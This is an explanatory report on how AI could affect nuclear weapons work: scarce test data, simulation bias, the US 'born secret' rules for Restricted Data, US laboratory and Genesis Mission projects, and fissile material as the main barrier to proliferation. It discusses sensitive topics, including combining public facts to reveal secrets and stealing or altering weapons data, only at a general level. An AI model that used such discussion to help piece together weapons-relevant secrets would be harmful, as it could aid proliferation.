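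Only experimental results can show whether a prediction is true. These are measurements from nuclear tests, subcritical experiments, laser shots and trials of materials or parts. The governments that carried out nuclear tests hold nearly all the detailed results, although universities and companies publish a great deal about ordinary materials.

Simulation output is much easier to get, since anyone with a code and enough computer time can produce more of it. Its value depends on the code, and the weapons laboratories keep their most sensitive codes and results secret.

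Documents such as reports, drawings and inspection records can explain why a designer made a choice, which a table of measurements can't. Libraries hold the basic science, while weapons programmes keep most of the sensitive documents in classified archives. A language model can use documents as text, but an engineer has to extract the numbers before training a surrogate model on them.

Bajema and Zarka stress that today's AI can directly affect only work that someone has turned into data a computer can process. Scanning an old report is only the first step, because a column of readings is of little use unless someone knows which instrument produced it, in what units, and whether the instrument was working properly. Preparing the data requires people who understand both the experiment and the AI, and Bajema and Zarka say that teams rarely have both skills.

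Even a government that owns the data may struggle to bring it together. Ahrens and colleagues wrote in NNSA's 2023 strategy that a single interface to all the agency's datasets was probably unachievable, because the sites' needs and formats differ so much. They proposed leaving the data at each site and giving users a common way to find and request it.

### Too few tests

Ahrens and colleagues report that NNSA has relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of past underground tests. Training an AI model usually takes tens of thousands to millions of samples. If each nuclear test counted as one sample, the United States would have 1,054, about a tenth of the low end of that range, and North Korea would have six.

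Counting each test as one sample understates the available data, because a test can produce many measurements. But those measurements all come from the same event, so they are much more useful for understanding that test than for predicting another. The tests also involved different devices and had different purposes, so only some are relevant to any one question.

Manufacturing data can also be scarce. Ahrens and colleagues say that the weapons complex often needs small quantities of unique parts, and that the failure of any one of them can be catastrophic. A car company can photograph a million bolts of the same design and train a model to spot the cracked ones. If a weapons factory makes 40 copies of a part and two are faulty, the model has two examples of a fault to learn from.

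The amount of data needed depends on the question. A surrogate model with a few inputs may need only hundreds of examples, and published research can supply part of the data in some fields, such as materials science. No public dataset can make up for the missing tests of how a complete weapon behaves.

### What simulated data can't correct

NNSA plans to fill many of the gaps in the data with simulation output. This works well when the only problem is too few examples, but it doesn't help when the simulation is wrong.

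Suppose a car company wants to train a model to predict how far a bumper crumples in a crash at a certain speed. Individual crash tests vary by about 10 per cent around the true average. The simulated crashes vary by the same amount, but they also overestimate the crumpling by 8 per cent on average. If the company averages *n* results, the typical error is

*typical error = √(bias² + scatter² / n)*

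where the bias is the consistent overestimate and the scatter is the variation between individual results.

| Data | Bias | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real crashes | 0% | 2.2% |
| 20 simulated crashes | 8% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 simulated crashes | 8% | 8.0% |
| 100,000 simulated crashes | 8% | 8.0% |

Extra simulations reduce the scatter but not the bias, so 20 real crashes give a better answer than 100,000 simulated ones. Mixing the two sets doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the real crashes would make up only 0.02 per cent of the examples and would have little effect on training unless the engineers gave them extra weight.

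The simulations are still useful because the company can't afford to crash every design at every speed. It can train the model on the simulations and use the real crashes to correct the model for similar conditions, as Livermore does in fusion research.

Agreement with past experiments can also hide an error. One version of the simulation might have a frame that is too stiff and a bumper that is too soft, while another has the opposite faults. Both could match every crash at 50 kilometres an hour but give different results at 80. The company could simulate a million crashes with each version and still not know which to trust, but one real crash at 80 might show which is closer. Weapon designers cannot run a full-scale test to check their simulations while the halt to testing lasts.

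### Secret from the start

The US Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information about atomic bombs. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it to generate energy. It excludes information that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

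Under a doctrine known as "born secret", Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it, whereas most other government secrets become classified only when an official decides they should be. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the doctrine applies even to someone who works out the information without ever having seen a classified document.

Taken literally, the definition would cover much of a physics course, so the regulation narrows it. It presumes that basic science and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are classified. For new information, officials have to consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and whether the public would benefit from it. They can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Until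 they decide, however, the regulation presumes that new information within the definition is secret.

Restricted Data also tends to stay secret. Unlike other classified documents, those containing Restricted Data can't become public automatically after a set time. A leak doesn't automatically declassify the information either. These rules help explain why data from decades-old tests is still unavailable for training public models.

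### Could an AI model's answer be Restricted Data?

No court has decided whether the output of an AI model can be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think it can, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They see a "high chance" that a court would hold someone liable for such output.

In the 1979 case *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had used public sources and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. A language model can also bring scattered information together, so the case is a reasonable precedent for AI.

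However, the case is a weak precedent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that it is the only case to deal directly with the born-secret doctrine, and that it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on the doctrine, or on whether the constitutional right to free speech protects the output of language models. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, about a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Court refused to stop publication because the government had not met the very high standard of proof required.

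Courts have been more willing to let the government control what software does. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. The ruling may matter more for a simulation code that an AI agent writes than for a chatbot's explanation.

The Code of Federal Regulations allows the Energy Department to classify information that a private person or company has produced without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can do this, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. A chatbot's answer might therefore fit the legal definition of Restricted Data before any official has classified it. Requiring written decisions from one of two senior officials is also impractical for a system that produces millions of answers a day.

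It is also unclear who would be responsible if a model's answer contained Restricted Data. Criminal penalties apply to people who communicate such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The person communicating it might be the developer, or perhaps a user who passes on the answer. Zhang and Henderson argue that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help show that it had reason to believe its model was dangerous. If so, the law could discourage companies from looking for these risks or publishing what they find.

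The definition doesn't mention accuracy, so the status of a wrong answer is also uncertain. A chatbot might invent a detail that fits the definition but has nothing to do with any real weapon. Officials could hardly correct it publicly, because calling it false would reveal something about the truth.

The consequences could be greater for models that anyone can download. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can retrieve secret information from a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights themselves may be born secret. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers or withdraw the model, but a company that has released its weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure for checking models before release.

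In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Department of Energy warned staff that generative tools may produce "controlled information" and told them to handle such output like any other spill of protected data. The policy excluded national security systems and most basic research, so it mainly covered ordinary office and technical work.

### Combining harmless facts

Public facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. For example, a company might report that its chief executive will be in Osaka on Tuesday, and a rival based there might announce a board meeting for the same day. Neither fact means much alone, but together they suggest a merger. A complete list can also reveal more than its individual entries. The job titles of everyone in a building, for instance, may show what the company is developing.

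The US Code of Federal Regulations allows officials to classify a document if it combines unclassified facts in a way that reveals something secret. They can also classify a large collection of unclassified information if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

AI could make such combinations easier to find. A collection of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. No analyst could consider them all, but a model can quickly search a large archive for related facts. But most combinations are worthless, and somebody still has to recognise the few that matter.

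Errors also build up. If a conclusion depends on five public claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 per cent*

assuming that the claims are independent. Combining facts can bring out what they imply, but it can't replace a measurement that nobody has published. The danger is greatest where reliable public information is nearly complete and only the connection is missing.

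The US government is already acting on this worry for other weapons. The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) describes how the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of unclassified weapons testing reports because it feared that adversaries could use AI to turn them into detailed profiles of weaknesses. The entry, which an AI system wrote for the OECD's database of AI incidents, doesn't mention nuclear weapons or show that anyone has used AI in this way. Foreign governments may also have saved copies while the reports were public.

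Withholding harmless information also weakens oversight, since researchers, journalists and members of Congress use it to check the government's work. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the tension between openness and the fear that adversaries will use language models to uncover secrets. It cites Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's complaint that officials had an incentive to classify too much, because for junior staff "the rule is stamp, stamp, stamp".

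Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can eventually use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may have to rely less on restricting information and more on obstacles that come later in building a weapon. The most obvious is obtaining fissile material.

The same risk applies to what people type into a chatbot. A laboratory employee could ask ten harmless questions that together reveal the subject of a secret project. The Department of Energy therefore told staff that their prompts must stay within a tool's data limits both individually and taken together.

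### Why public models can be fluent and wrong

A language model learns which words are likely to follow others. This works well on well-documented subjects, where accurate statements are common enough in the training text. On secret subjects, the model may have seen hundreds of explanations of the basic science but only guesses about the details, and it can write about both in the same confident style.

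For example, the internet contains many supposed versions of a soft drink's secret recipe, some copied from one another. A model could produce a convincing recipe by repeating the most common guess or blending several. The model would be more likely to give a guess that had been repeated often, even though repetition doesn't make a guess more accurate.

Secrecy also prevents the people best able to correct false public claims about nuclear weapons from doing so. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in public sources, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication. False claims may therefore go uncorrected and end up in the training data of later models.

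Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to check a model's answers, because their staff can't openly compare them with classified reports. When NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons, it had to write the list at a classification level it could share with the company.

A public model that is often wrong could still be useful to a specialist, who might reject a mistake that a novice would miss and save time with the rest of the answer.

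Better reasoning could reduce the problem, because a model doesn't need to have read an answer that it can work out from public physics. Zhang and Henderson want evaluations of AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing their own research with software tools. Errors in public text would affect such a system less. But it would still need measurements to check its conclusions, and users without those measurements couldn't be sure it was right.

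### Training on secret data

States that hold the measurements are in a much better position. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, "including unique weapons testing data", to build AI models comparable to the most advanced general ones. The laboratory expects this to speed up weapons design, experiments and production. The document is a request for sustained investment, so it describes plans rather than results.

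The test data could not train a leading language model on its own, since such models learn from vast amounts of text. A more realistic approach would be to start with an existing model and adapt it. Engineers can do this in two ways:

- **Retrieval:** Software searches an archive for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights stay the same.
- **Fine-tuning:** Engineers train the model further on the documents, so that some of the information becomes part of its weights.

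Ahrens and colleagues planned to tune models on classified data in the 2024 financial year to create an assistant for weapon designers. They thought it would especially help new staff understand earlier work. This goal is more modest than predicting how a weapon will behave, and the small number of tests matters less because the assistant can learn from documents.

Retrieval is easier to reconcile with secrecy than fine-tuning, because the software can check whether a user is allowed to see a document before giving it to the model. A fine-tuned model mixes information from many documents in its weights, so engineers can't reliably hide one document's contents from one user and show them to another. Under the classification rules, two Secret facts may also become Top Secret when combined, so an assistant could write an answer more sensitive than any document it used.

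A laboratory that trains a model on test data also has to hold some of the data back to check the model, which makes a small dataset smaller. Holding back 200 of the 1,054 US tests would leave 854 for training. A language model's training text might also include old reports of the 200 results, so the engineers would have to remove those reports too.

NNSA is also making it easier to share data between sites. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud authorised for such data across the organisation. NNSA says the system will connect laboratories, factories and other sites, and support engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the initiative behind Aires Tide.

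The cloud addresses one of the obstacles identified in the 2023 strategy, which called for better links between sites and easier access to their data. It doesn't produce experimental results or correct old records. NNSA doesn't say how much test data the cloud will hold, or whether Los Alamos will use it to train the models it has proposed.

Secrecy still slows organisations that hold the data. They can't freely send a difficult problem to a university or use whatever commercial tool they like. Ahrens and colleagues suggest giving outside researchers public problems that closely resemble the secret ones. This lets a laboratory benefit from outside ideas, but its own staff must still test whether a method that works on the substitute also works on the real problem.

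### A richer target for theft

Digital records are much easier to steal in bulk than paper ones. A million sheets of paper weigh about five tonnes. At 3,000 characters a page, the same text takes up about three gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Digital records can also be searched, so a thief who can't read everything may still find the useful parts.

Data prepared for AI would also be more useful to a foreign weapons programme, which could use the same labels, units and explanations that help a laboratory's engineers. A fine-tuned model might reveal information from many documents, and a stolen surrogate could give some of a simulation's answers without the code that produced them. The thief, like any other user, would have trouble knowing where the surrogate was reliable.

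The way an organisation stores its data affects how much an intruder can take. Keeping records at separate sites, as Ahrens and colleagues proposed, can limit the damage from one break-in. A shared system gives more people access and may let an intruder reach more than one site, although central monitoring could make the theft easier to detect. Isolating a network from the internet blocks many attacks but doesn't stop an employee with legitimate access from copying files.

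Stolen data would be most useful to a state that already has capable designers, computers and fissile material. It could give such a state measurements that it could otherwise get only from its own tests.

An intruder could also change the data instead of copying it. Small changes to thousands of measurements may be harder to notice than a missing file, and they could bias the predictions of a model that uses the data. Laboratories can guard against this by keeping protected copies of the original data and recording every change. Department of Energy policy already required some of this by telling users of generative AI to document their data sources and any alterations.

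## How are nuclear-armed states using AI, and could it give them new warheads without test explosions?

Scientists at the three US weapons laboratories have used an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer since 2025, and the US government now wants AI to shorten the development of weapon components "from years to months". Officials have published many goals but few results, and the best-known result, Aires Tide, is a flight test vehicle, not a warhead. China and India have disclosed much less.

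AI can probably help a state with good test records modify its warheads without test explosions. It is much less able to give that state confidence in a warhead unlike any it has tested.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. It said the purpose was national security research, and its examples included treating disease, detecting biological and cyber threats, and protecting the power grid, but not designing warheads.

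OpenAI staff delivered the model's weights in May in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, according to Vox. By 28 August, OpenAI's o3 was running on the classified machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory named two uses: studying how plutonium ages and ensuring safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse measurements, plan experiments and run its facilities better.

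The scientists who spoke to Vox in January 2026 had larger ambitions, which would mean changing warheads and not just studying their plutonium to help preserve them. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, wondered whether AI could help develop a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped and contains no toxic chemicals. He also hoped to make components cheaper, safer and easier to manufacture.

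Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said that scientists could give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". Venado runs conventional simulations as well as AI, so OpenAI's model may contribute little to this. Grider was also surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. That shows it is popular, but not how much time it saves or whether it improves their work.

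The most detailed published results come from Venado's first year, before it became classified. One team trained a model with up to 3 billion adjustable values to predict how and when five materials, including steel, aluminium and shale, would break. Earlier models usually needed retraining for each material. Los Alamos National Laboratory called the results promising but preliminary, and said that much smaller models sometimes did well too. The work is relevant to bridges and drilling as well as weapons.

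It is also unclear how far Los Alamos National Laboratory has gone in training AI on old nuclear test results. Vox reported that the results are "now training data", but in August 2026 the laboratory was still seeking investment for the advanced models it wants to build from them. It may already have trained smaller models on the results, or let OpenAI's model search them.

### The Genesis Mission

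President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), told the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, datasets, AI agents and automated laboratories in a single platform. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the order does not mention warheads. Its six priority fields include nuclear energy and advanced manufacturing.

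On 1 December, NNSA (2025) asked companies, universities and others how AI could support its work, including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". It also wanted partners to help develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering.

The Energy Department's first list had 26 scientific and technical challenges. Seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Several of the seven are defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material or spotting a secret weapons programme.

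An expanded list of 33 challenges, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, has three that deal directly with making or improving US weapons:

- **Components and whole weapons:** AI agents would set up simulations, build meshes, plan tests and sort through results, for both nuclear and conventional weapons. The department expects this to reduce development "from years to months".
- **Materials:** AI would choose candidates by simulation, direct robotic laboratories and use the results to plan the next experiments. The aim is to reduce months of development to days.
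- **Experiments and production:** AI would help to plan experiments and use old stockpile records to judge whether factories could make a proposed design.

The department says weapons staff will remain responsible for the most important technical judgements. Its timetable covers both design and certification, the formal judgement that a weapon will work. AI can speed up the paperwork and calculations behind certification more easily than it can speed up the experiments, and the department does not say how many of the months saved would come from each.

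*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the American think tank IFP, calls for clearer goals and measurable results. It also says the original 26 challenges came largely from existing research projects at the national laboratories. If one of these projects succeeds, it will therefore be hard to tell how much Genesis contributed.

The budget for Genesis is also unclear. Vox described it as a $320 million initiative when the department announced it in 2025, but Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion in July 2026. Neither figure shows how much will go to warheads. Separately, a July 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million to use AI in its national security work.

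Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 Genesis projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Livermore leads 10 more and takes part in 19 others, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory and criticises its weapons work. The group argues that even basic science projects may strengthen the staff, equipment and computing that weapons designers use. This is plausible, but it also means that nobody can tell from the number of projects how much of Genesis supports weapons work.

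The executive order required the department to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. NNSA had already presented Aires Tide as a Genesis product in June. The order also requires an annual report to the President on measurable scientific advances, the first due by 24 November 2026, but does not require the department to publish it.

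### Mission and Vision

Moving Venado to the classified network interrupted several unclassified research projects. According to Vox, this is a big reason Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which the laboratory announced in October 2025.

Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, Los Alamos National Laboratory's current machine for weapons simulation. NNSA (2025) says Mission will help scientists "assess and modernize" the nuclear stockpile "without nuclear testing". Vision will do unclassified research in fields including materials, energy and medicine. Both will run AI as well as conventional simulations, and the laboratory says their AI capabilities will be similar.

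Neither Mission nor Vision has produced results yet. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reports that Mission's first section is due to arrive in late 2026 and that the two systems are due to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

NNSA (2026) reports that its head, Brandon Williams, expects the new machines to cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". Taken literally, going from one month to one minute is a speedup of about 43,000 times. Los Alamos expects each conventional processor to be over three times as fast as those in Crossroads, and each AI processor to be over 12 times as fast as those in Venado. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from working differently, such as by using surrogates and agents more. Los Alamos says more cautiously that agents can save this much time "in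 some cases".

### What other states have disclosed

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports. It found that the United States had published by far the most official information on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. This ranking measures openness, so it does not show which country uses AI most.

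Saalman lists Chinese uses of AI mainly in delivery and surveillance, such as missile guidance, radar, bombers and drones. She includes simulation and modelling, but in connection with satellites rather than warheads. China's 2017 national AI plan mentioned nuclear matters only briefly, in a passage on the security of power stations. China has not announced a nuclear test since 1996, so its warhead designers have much the same reasons to use AI as American designers do, and the lack of published detail is weak evidence that they don't use it.

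One reported Chinese AI project involves warheads, but it is for arms control. According to the Indian technology site Sify, the system could let inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

Saalman found signs that manufacturers in India use AI in producing missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. Indian officials talk about AI in conventional weapons but avoid discussing nuclear uses.

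Her survey doesn't cover Britain, France or Russia. None of the three has announced a full-scale nuclear test since 1996, and all maintain their warheads with supercomputers, smaller experiments and old test results. Surrogates and coding agents would be useful for the same work there. This is a good reason to expect their laboratories to use AI, but it doesn't show how much progress they have made.

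### Would faster warhead design discourage rivals?

Williams sees AI as a way to respond faster to other countries' weapons. In September 2026, he wrote that NNSA should devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond the warheads it already plans to build. He argued that if the United States can quickly field a weapon tailored to a new threat, its rivals have less reason to create that threat.

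Suppose a rival spends ten years developing a new type of weapon, and the United States needs twelve years to field a response. The rival then has an advantage for twelve years. If AI and 3D printing cut the response time to three years, the advantage lasts only three, and the rival may decide that the weapon isn't worth developing.

This could feed an arms race, because rivals can't be sure that the United States will use its new speed only to respond. They may build more weapons or try to become equally fast. Williams anticipates this objection and rejects the comparison with the Cold War. He thinks the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race.

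The distinction is real because a country can improve its factories without making more warheads. But Williams also wants new kinds of weapons, and rivals would have to respond to those as well as to the factories. The Energy Department justifies its Genesis weapons work by saying that adversaries intend to speed up their own development and that the United States "cannot risk falling behind". This reasoning closely resembles the action-reaction cycle that worries critics. David Beck, whom Trump had nominated to a senior NNSA post, likewise spoke of "a continued advantage over U.S. adversaries" in designing and making nuclear weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025).

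Williams's argument also depends on the United States staying ahead. If Russia and China could also respond in three years, a new American weapon would give only a three-year advantage. That might discourage everyone from starting, but it could also speed up the competition, since 24 years would allow eight three-year responses instead of two twelve-year ones. Saalman reports that Chinese experts worry that AI will intensify arms races, even as China pursues capabilities similar to America's. These experts are discussing military AI in general rather than warhead design, but their reaction fits the objection better than Williams's prediction.

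Rivals would also have to believe that the United States could produce a new warhead quickly. Aires Tide is the main public evidence that it could, but a warhead also needs certification and factories, including ones that make plutonium cores, which Los Alamos has only recently started producing again.

Other critics are more concerned about oversight. Tri-Valley CAREs warns that AI could speed up weapons work while environmental reviews and public meetings remain as slow and limited as they are now. It also fears that AI might summarise a safety rule wrongly or miss a hazard, leaving workers without proper protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

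### Changing a warhead without a test

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers." If he is right, the question of whether AI can replace nuclear tests largely extends the older argument about simulation.

Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation and computing at Livermore, said the laboratory's newest supercomputer could simulate everything from a weapon at rest to its full explosion. He called it "the new test facility" in an interview carried by Aspen Public Radio (2025).

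Officials have argued for years that this is enough even for a new warhead, provided it uses familiar parts. In the 2000s, the United States planned a Reliable Replacement Warhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb* reports that Thomas D'Agostino, then in charge of NNSA's warhead programmes, said it would not need a test because it built on components that had already been tested. Congress later stopped funding the project, and the United States never built the warhead.

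France similarly used its last nuclear tests, in 1995 and 1996, to validate a design that could tolerate small changes. Its scientists then relied on simulation and laboratory experiments to certify the warheads that its missiles carry today. A state can therefore introduce a new warhead without a new test explosion, even without today's AI, though the French warheads still depended on a tested design.

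AI could make this approach easier. With a surrogate, designers can examine many more variations of a part and look for one that still works if a material ages or a factory makes a small error. They can also study more possible defects in existing warheads and choose the experiments most likely to reveal a mistake in the code.

Simulation can even find faults that a test explosion would miss. Popular Science's *Advanced Supercomputer Models Supplant Real-World Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2011) describes a problem that scientists found in a weapon's ballistics (its flight). An underground explosion could not have revealed it.

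Nor does a successful test prove as much as it seems to. If a weapon has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

A weapon that fails half the time still has an even chance of passing a single test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent would fail, a state would need 59 tests without a failure, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. No state would explode that many copies of one warhead for this purpose. A state that resumed testing would still need good simulations to interpret the results.

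### Where simulation needs a test

Nuclear tests also gave scientists information they could not calculate. According to the National Academies, early designers knew the physics was too complex to work out entirely from basic laws. They used calculations to judge whether a design was feasible, and tests to prove that it worked. A nuclear explosion releases so much energy so quickly that the overall result is sensitive to small details of the processes involved.

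Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* recounts that many experienced weapons scientists therefore doubted that models could replace tests. They thought replacing tests would violate the scientific method, in which an experiment decides whether a hypothesis is right. Computers have improved enormously since then, and the laboratories now have three decades of smaller experiments to draw on. But AI doesn't remove the original problem, because a model trained on simulations inherits their assumptions.

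The risk grows as designers make more changes. Suppose that each change to a warhead has a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, and that the changes don't affect one another. After 30 changes, the chance that all of them are harmless is

*0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent*

If better simulations and experiments raise the figure for each change to 99.9 per cent, the chance for all 30 rises to 97 per cent. AI could help with this, but with AI's help designers might also be tempted to accept a design with 300 changes, for which the chance falls back to 74 per cent even at the higher figure. In a real warhead the changes may interact, which makes the total risk harder to estimate.

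AI may also weaken the human judgement that the laboratories rely on to certify weapons. Vox notes that young scientists once learned by doing the routine work that AI can now do. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist at the Los Alamos AI office, said the laboratory would have to be "intentional about how we train the next generation". Few people with experience of nuclear tests are still working, so most future designers will have learned from simulations and smaller experiments. If they also leave much of the simulation work to AI, they may be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

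The case for relying on simulation is strong when changes stay close to a tested design, and AI should make it somewhat stronger. Sceptics have the better argument when the design is radically new. Outsiders can't tell which changes are close enough to a tested design, because that depends on secret details of the designs and the test results.

### What this means for the test ban

If simulation is good enough for the warheads a state wants, that state has less reason to test and can accept a permanent ban more easily. NNSA's description of Mission, which promises to modernise as well as maintain the stockpile without testing, supports this view. Scientific American reports that, at least for now, the new data for Genesis will come from experiments such as X-ray films of imploding mock materials rather than from nuclear tests, and that AI will help to schedule and direct those experiments.

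As simulation improves, a test ban does less to prevent new weapons. The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits explosions, not computer models, and its monitoring stations can't detect a design study. When India refused to sign, it objected that the treaty would let established nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. AI strengthens that objection. A state with few test results might also conclude that the ban preserves its rivals' advantage, and so have more reason to test.

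If AI can't provide enough confidence in new designs, the test ban still limits them. A state could then stay close to designs it has tested, or press for the right to test. In 2011, Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent of the treaty, called supercomputers helpful but no substitute for testing, and said the United States should not give up its legal right to test. AI could add to the pressure for testing by producing many promising designs that nobody can certify without an explosion.

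BISI's *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, a forecast by a small British institute, judges a return to nuclear testing highly unlikely in the short term, despite the ambitions of American and Russian leaders. It mainly cites public opposition over cost, health and the environment. Better simulation makes it easier for governments to go without tests, but a government could still resume testing for political reasons, such as matching a rival's test, even if its scientists saw no need.

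## Who would gain most, and is design what holds them back?

Faster design could make the biggest difference to a state that can produce fissile material but has never built a weapon. Most states and groups without nuclear weapons lack the material, and faster design work won't give them any. Nuclear-armed states can use AI for far more design work than anyone else, but they already have the material and working designs.

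### Why fissile material comes first

Like Bajema and Zarka, Shaw and colleagues rank material above design. They call getting enough of it the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon, as does the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US government documents.

Fissile material is hard to obtain, mostly for physical reasons. Only a small fraction of natural uranium is fissile, and separating it takes specialised plants. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then extracted at a chemical plant that can handle highly radioactive fuel. Governments also restrict exports of the equipment, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check civilian plants for missing material.

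Design needs little more than offices and computers. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, add that the final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories that outsiders find hard to spot. Producing the fissile material usually requires large installations or gives off detectable emissions, so foreign governments concentrate on watching the material.

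Design and material production can also go on at the same time, which limits what faster design can save:

*time to a first weapon = the longer of (material time, design time) + time to build*

Suppose a country needs eight years to produce the material, three to finish a design during that time, and one more to build the weapon. The total is nine years. If AI cuts the design work from three years to one, the total is still nine, because the design would be finished before the material either way.

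Suppose a second country has an advanced civilian nuclear industry and could produce the material in a year. Its first weapon would take four years, and the same AI would cut that to two. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce the material but have not built a weapon. Design could be the slower task for some of them if they decided to build weapons.

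### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory began an experiment to find out whether a country could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts were wondering which "Nth" country would be next. The laboratory gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, and a third joined later. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

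By 1967, they had a design the laboratory considered workable. A weapons designer told them it "would have made a pretty impressive bang". The work took about three person-years.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* gives the popular reading that the limiting factor was fissile material, not scientific know-how. Producing the material was the major expense in the experiment's own cost estimate, which supports the claim about material.

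James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, did not think that any three physicists could have produced the design. The participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they had the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They also assumed that their imaginary country had the necessary workshops and test facilities. Nobody built the device, and the US Energy Department still keeps secret the conclusions about whether the design was practicable. The participants thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

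The experiment suggests a rough limit on what AI can add to the design of a simple weapon. If three good physicists can produce a design in three person-years, an AI that did all their work instantly would save three person-years, which is very little in a programme that employs hundreds or thousands of people. A government that can build and run an enrichment plant can probably also find three good physicists. A group that can't find them would gain more from the AI, but it would probably lack the plant too.

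### Why documents may not be enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the main argument on the other side, that weapons development depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argue that if the designers stopped work and died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

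Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, gives some of the evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

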